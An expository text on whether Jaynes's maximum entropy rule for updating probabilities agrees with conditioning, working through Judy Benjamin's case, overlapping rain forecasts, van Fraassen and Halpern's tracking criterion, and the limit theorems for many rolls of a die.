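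When all the possible messages concern the same partition, there is always some distribution on the large space that makes Jeffrey's formula correct for every one of them. Suppose that a look through the window leads to a probability of 0.7 for a wet lawn six times out of ten and 0.2 otherwise, which averages to the prior of 0.5. Jeffrey's formula then gives probabilities of 0.59 and 0.24 for rain, and with the same weights these average to its prior of 0.45.

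### Posteriors that do not average to the prior

Conditioning always has this averaging property, which reflection requires. In any large space, Judy's prior probability for Blue is the average of her probabilities for Blue given each message she might receive, weighted by the probability of that message. So the rule's answers can agree with conditioning in some large space only if they also average to the prior.

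If the officer will report odds within Red and nothing else, the rule agrees with conditioning only if Judy is certain beforehand that he will tell her nothing new. Under the rule, even odds leave the probability of Blue at 0.5 and any other odds raise it, to 0.533 in the case of 3 to 1 or 1 to 3. Suppose that he will state one of these three odds, and that even odds have probability t. The rule's answers then average to 0.5t + 0.533(1 − t). Conditioning requires this average to equal the prior of 0.5, which happens only if t = 1.

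Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony published an argument of this form in 1971 against Jaynes's principle, as applied to evidence that fixes an expected value. If the object that weighs 1, 2 or 3 kg with equal probability turns out to have an expected weight of 2.5 kg, the rule lowers the probability of 2 kg from 0.333 to 0.268. An expected weight of 1.5 kg lowers it to the same number, and every other value except 2 kg lowers it too. In a 1973 reply to critics, Friedman concluded that if a probability can go down but can't go up, it was too high to begin with. Teddy Seidenfeld strengthened the result in *Entropy and Uncertainty* (1986), showing that, under very weak conditions, no large space makes conditioning agree with the rule when the messages state a conditional probability, as Judy's does.

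The calculation depends on the list of possible messages. If the officer might also have told Judy that she was certainly in Red, that message would lower Blue to 0, and the average could equal her prior probability for Blue. If the messages giving odds of 3 to 1 and 1 to 3 are equally probable, this happens when Judy gives the third message a probability of about 6%. So 0.533 is the correct answer for some officers. But Judy would have to know a good deal about her officer to be sure that he was one of them, and the rule doesn't use that information.

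### Two overlapping events

We might hope that the rule does better with messages simpler than conditional probabilities. Grünwald and Halpern consider messages that state the probabilities of two overlapping events, such as forecasts of rain for two neighbouring towns. All four combinations of rain and no rain are possible, and the stated probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1.

They call a message *Jeffrey-like* if imposing one of its two probabilities produces the other. In the earlier example of linked towns, a forecast of 0.8 for the first town alone raised the chance of rain in the second from 0.5 to 0.68. A message with forecasts of 0.8 and 0.68 is Jeffrey-like, and one with 0.8 and 0.7 is not. If we plot every possible pair of forecasts as a point in a square, the Jeffrey-like pairs lie on two lines, which have zero area.

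Their theorem is that, when exactly two messages are possible, the rule can agree with conditioning on both only if both are Jeffrey-like. Because the rule's answers have an exponential form, each message multiplies a state's prior probability by a number A if it rains in the first town and by a number B if it rains in the second, so by AB if it rains in both, and then divides by a total Z. If the rule agrees with conditioning, the average of each state's new probabilities over the two messages must equal its prior probability. If each message is weighted by its probability divided by its Z, the state with no rain requires the weights to add up to 1, and the other three states require the weighted averages of A, B and AB all to be 1. A and B must therefore be uncorrelated. But two quantities that each take different values for the two messages are always correlated, so one of them must be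 the same for both messages, and hence equal to 1. A multiplier of 1 means that the forecast for that town already followed from the other one.

Suppose, for example, that the weather in the two towns is independent and that rain has probability 1/2 in each. A forecaster issues either 0.6 for both towns or 0.4 for both, equally often. The rule keeps the towns independent, so its probability for rain in both is 0.36 after a forecast of 0.6 and 0.16 after a forecast of 0.4. These average to 0.26, but the prior probability was 0.25. The rule does not take into account that the two towns always get the same forecast.

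The theorem covers only two possible messages. In the conference version of their paper, Grünwald and Halpern allow that the rule may agree with conditioning for special combinations of more than two, and the independent towns provide an example. If the forecaster issues all four combinations of 0.6 and 0.4 equally often, the rule's answers for rain in both towns are 0.36, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16, which average to exactly the prior of 0.25. The answers for the other three states also average to their priors. With this prior and these four messages, any other frequencies break the agreement. The condition is easily broken, but separate weather stations working independently might come close to meeting it.

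### Tracking the statistics

Van Fraassen and Halpern (2016), in *Updating Probability*, turn the averaging requirement into a general criterion. They start from the idea that a person's probabilities should at least be able to match the proportions in some population, and that updating should preserve this possibility. In their partly invented example, the US Senate has 44 Republicans, two of them women, and 56 Democrats, five of them women. An agent who knows all this learns that every woman has left the Senate, and conditions on it. The probability that a senator is a Republican rises from 0.44 to 42/93, or about 0.452. Someone whose state space distinguishes only the parties can make the same change, though not by conditioning on any event in that space, and the new probabilities will still match the Senate.

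An updating policy satisfies Van Fraassen and Halpern's *tracking* criterion if the person's prior and possible posteriors could be the coarse version of such a better-informed agent's. They prove that, when there are finitely many possible posteriors, this holds exactly when the prior is a mixture of them with positive weight on each. Their equivalent test for a finite state space is that the prior expected value of any quantity lies strictly between its lowest and highest possible posterior expected values, unless those two are equal.

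People can easily violate this in ordinary life. In their example, a doctor tells a patient the probability that he has a virus, and says that a positive blood test would at least double it and a negative one would not change it. Suppose the probability is 10% now and would be 20% after a positive test. If three tests in ten come out positive, a negative test must lower it to 5.7%.

The criterion doesn't require conditioning, or even that the prior and message together determine a unique posterior. Jeffrey conditioning satisfies it unless the probabilities can move in only one direction, as when a person looking at cloth by candlelight could become more confident that it is green but never less. The rule violates the criterion in Judy's case. Van Fraassen and Halpern acknowledge that adding details to the story can remove the violation, but object that Jaynes meant his method for cases with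 no other information. They also report that the philosopher Jon Williamson accepts the violation but still defends the rule.

How much this matters depends on how the rule is used. Someone who revises opinions over time can, like Judy, lose money to a bookmaker if the posteriors they might reach don't average to their prior. A program that draws conclusions from a fixed list of statements receives no new messages, so it has no set of possible posteriors to compare with its prior.

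### Is a constraint something one learns?

Some reply that the test does not apply. Skyrms (1987), in *Updating, Supposing, and MAXENT*, distinguishes using the rule to update a person's opinions from using it to work out a supposition, by moving from one set of chances to another. He finds that the rule falls short of the standards of coherence over time that govern updating, but that it is reasonable for supposition, provided that the constraint set is closed and convex.

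The distinction removes the contradiction in the example of the weights. We can suppose that the expected weight is 1.5 kg, and separately that it is 2.5 kg, and find 2 kg less probable under each supposition. Our current probability for 2 kg doesn't have to be an average of the two results, because we don't expect either supposition to be the next thing we learn. An engineer asks the same kind of question in working out how a die would behave if somebody had loaded it to score 4.5 on average and otherwise changed it as little as possible. But the rule then no longer applies to Judy, since she wasn't supposing anything when she received the radio message.

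The other reply is that a constraint is not an event. Caticha's *Relative Entropy and Inductive Inference* presents relative entropy as a tool for cases where new information takes the form of a constraint. In the small space, such information has no prior probability, so we can't average over the possible constraints. But receiving the information is still an event, and a person can usually have some opinion about how likely it was. Grove and Halpern add that Judy's own probabilities don't satisfy the officer's statement when she hears it, so it can't be a true report about her beliefs.

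The defenders have a practical point, since Judy would hardly have worked out probabilities for every possible radio message before calling. Grünwald and Halpern concede that people may discover which large space they needed only after the message arrives, and that even small spaces can be unmanageable. If a state records which of 100 people have a disease, there are 2^100 states before we add any messages. They suggest ignoring the extra information as an alternative worth studying. Ignoring it gives prisoner a the right probability if the jailer tosses a coin.

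### Many rolls of a die

In one kind of case, the rule agrees with conditioning almost exactly. Suppose we roll a fair die n times and learn only that the average score was 4.5. This is an event in the space of all sequences of n rolls, so we can condition on it to find the distribution of the first roll. With two rolls, the total must be 9, so the possible sequences are 3 and 6, 4 and 5, 5 and 4, and 6 and 3. The first roll is therefore equally likely to be 3, 4, 5 or 6. The table shows how this distribution changes as n grows.

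| Number of rolls | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.188 | 0.263 | 0.313 |
| 10 | 0.047 | 0.077 | 0.119 | 0.176 | 0.247 | 0.334 |
| 100 | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.115 | 0.166 | 0.241 | 0.346 |
| The rule's answer | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

This is because, for large n, the probability that n rolls of a fair die produce a particular set of frequencies is roughly exp(−nD), where D is the relative entropy of those frequencies to the uniform distribution. So if the rolls average 4.5, their frequencies are increasingly likely, as n grows, to be close to the ones that minimise D. In 1,000 rolls, sequences with the rule's frequencies outnumber by tens of millions to one those whose frequencies also average 4.5 but rise in equal steps from one to six. Conditioning on the average affects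 every roll equally, so the probability that the first roll is a six equals the expected proportion of sixes.

Van Campenhout and Cover proved a general version, which does not require a uniform prior, in *Maximum entropy and conditional probability* (1981), and Csiszár later extended it to convex constraints. As the number of independent observations grows, the distribution of any one of them, given the observed average, approaches the distribution closest to the prior among those whose expected value equals that average. According to Van Fraassen and Halpern, Skyrms concluded from his own work on the connection that the rule "escapes dynamic incoherence by a hair's breadth".

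These theorems are consistent with Friedman and Shimony's result that the rule agrees with conditioning only if the person is certain to hear nothing surprising. This condition nearly holds for many rolls of a fair die, because the average will almost certainly be close to 3.5. Messages that would move the rule's probabilities a long way are too improbable to matter much when those probabilities are averaged over all the possible messages. For example, an average of exactly 4.5 over 100 rolls has a probability of about one in two billion. Anyone who saw it would do better to doubt the theorems' assumption that the die was fair.

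### From an observed average to an expected value

The theorems are about the rolls that went into the average. Jaynes sometimes posed his problem this way. In a version that Van Fraassen and Halpern quote, a single piece of photographic film records a few thousand tosses of a black die with white spots. The film's density reveals the average number of spots but not how often each face came up, and Jaynes asks for an estimate of those frequencies. If we consider every sequence of tosses equally probable, conditioning on the average gives almost exactly his answer.

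In the Brandeis version, Jaynes asked about the next toss, so he had to turn an observed average into an expected value. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, calls this step a constraint rule. The usual rule sets the expected value equal to the observed average. Uffink argues that Jaynes's justification for it is unsatisfactory, that other constraint rules are available, and that they can lead to very different probabilities. He also holds that the choice of rule is crucial to whether maximum entropy conflicts with conditioning.

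Suppose that ten rolls of a die average 4.5. Someone who is certain that the die is fair and the rolls are independent will still give a six on the eleventh roll a probability of 1/6. Their expected value for that roll stays at 3.5, and the observed average doesn't constrain it.

A second person thinks the die may be loaded and spreads their prior evenly over all its possible biases. As with the bag of marbles, this adds one imaginary roll of each face, so the expected score of the next roll is (45 + 21)/16, or 4.125. If we impose this expected score on a uniform prior over the faces, the rule gives a six a probability of 0.270, compared with 0.347 under the usual constraint.

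Jaynes knew that a measured average is uncertain. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2005), a paper in NASA's technical archive with the same title as Ferro and colleagues' work, lists three options he considered: treating the measured value as exact, adapting the method to allow for the uncertainty, or adding constraints on the variance. He dismissed the second as ad hoc, but the paper argues that it is the only one the laws of probability support.

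With thousands of rolls this uncertainty almost disappears, and the second person's expected score is practically 4.5, but conditioning still gives a slightly different answer from the rule. All sets of frequencies that give an average score of 4.5 are equally probable for this person, so the probabilities for the next roll are the averages of those frequencies: 0.062, 0.078, 0.103, 0.153, 0.261 and 0.342, from one to six. The difference would be larger for someone with firmer opinions about how people load dice. For instance, a gambler who knows that cheats usually weight the face opposite the six would expect many more sixes and fewer fives than either calculation gives.
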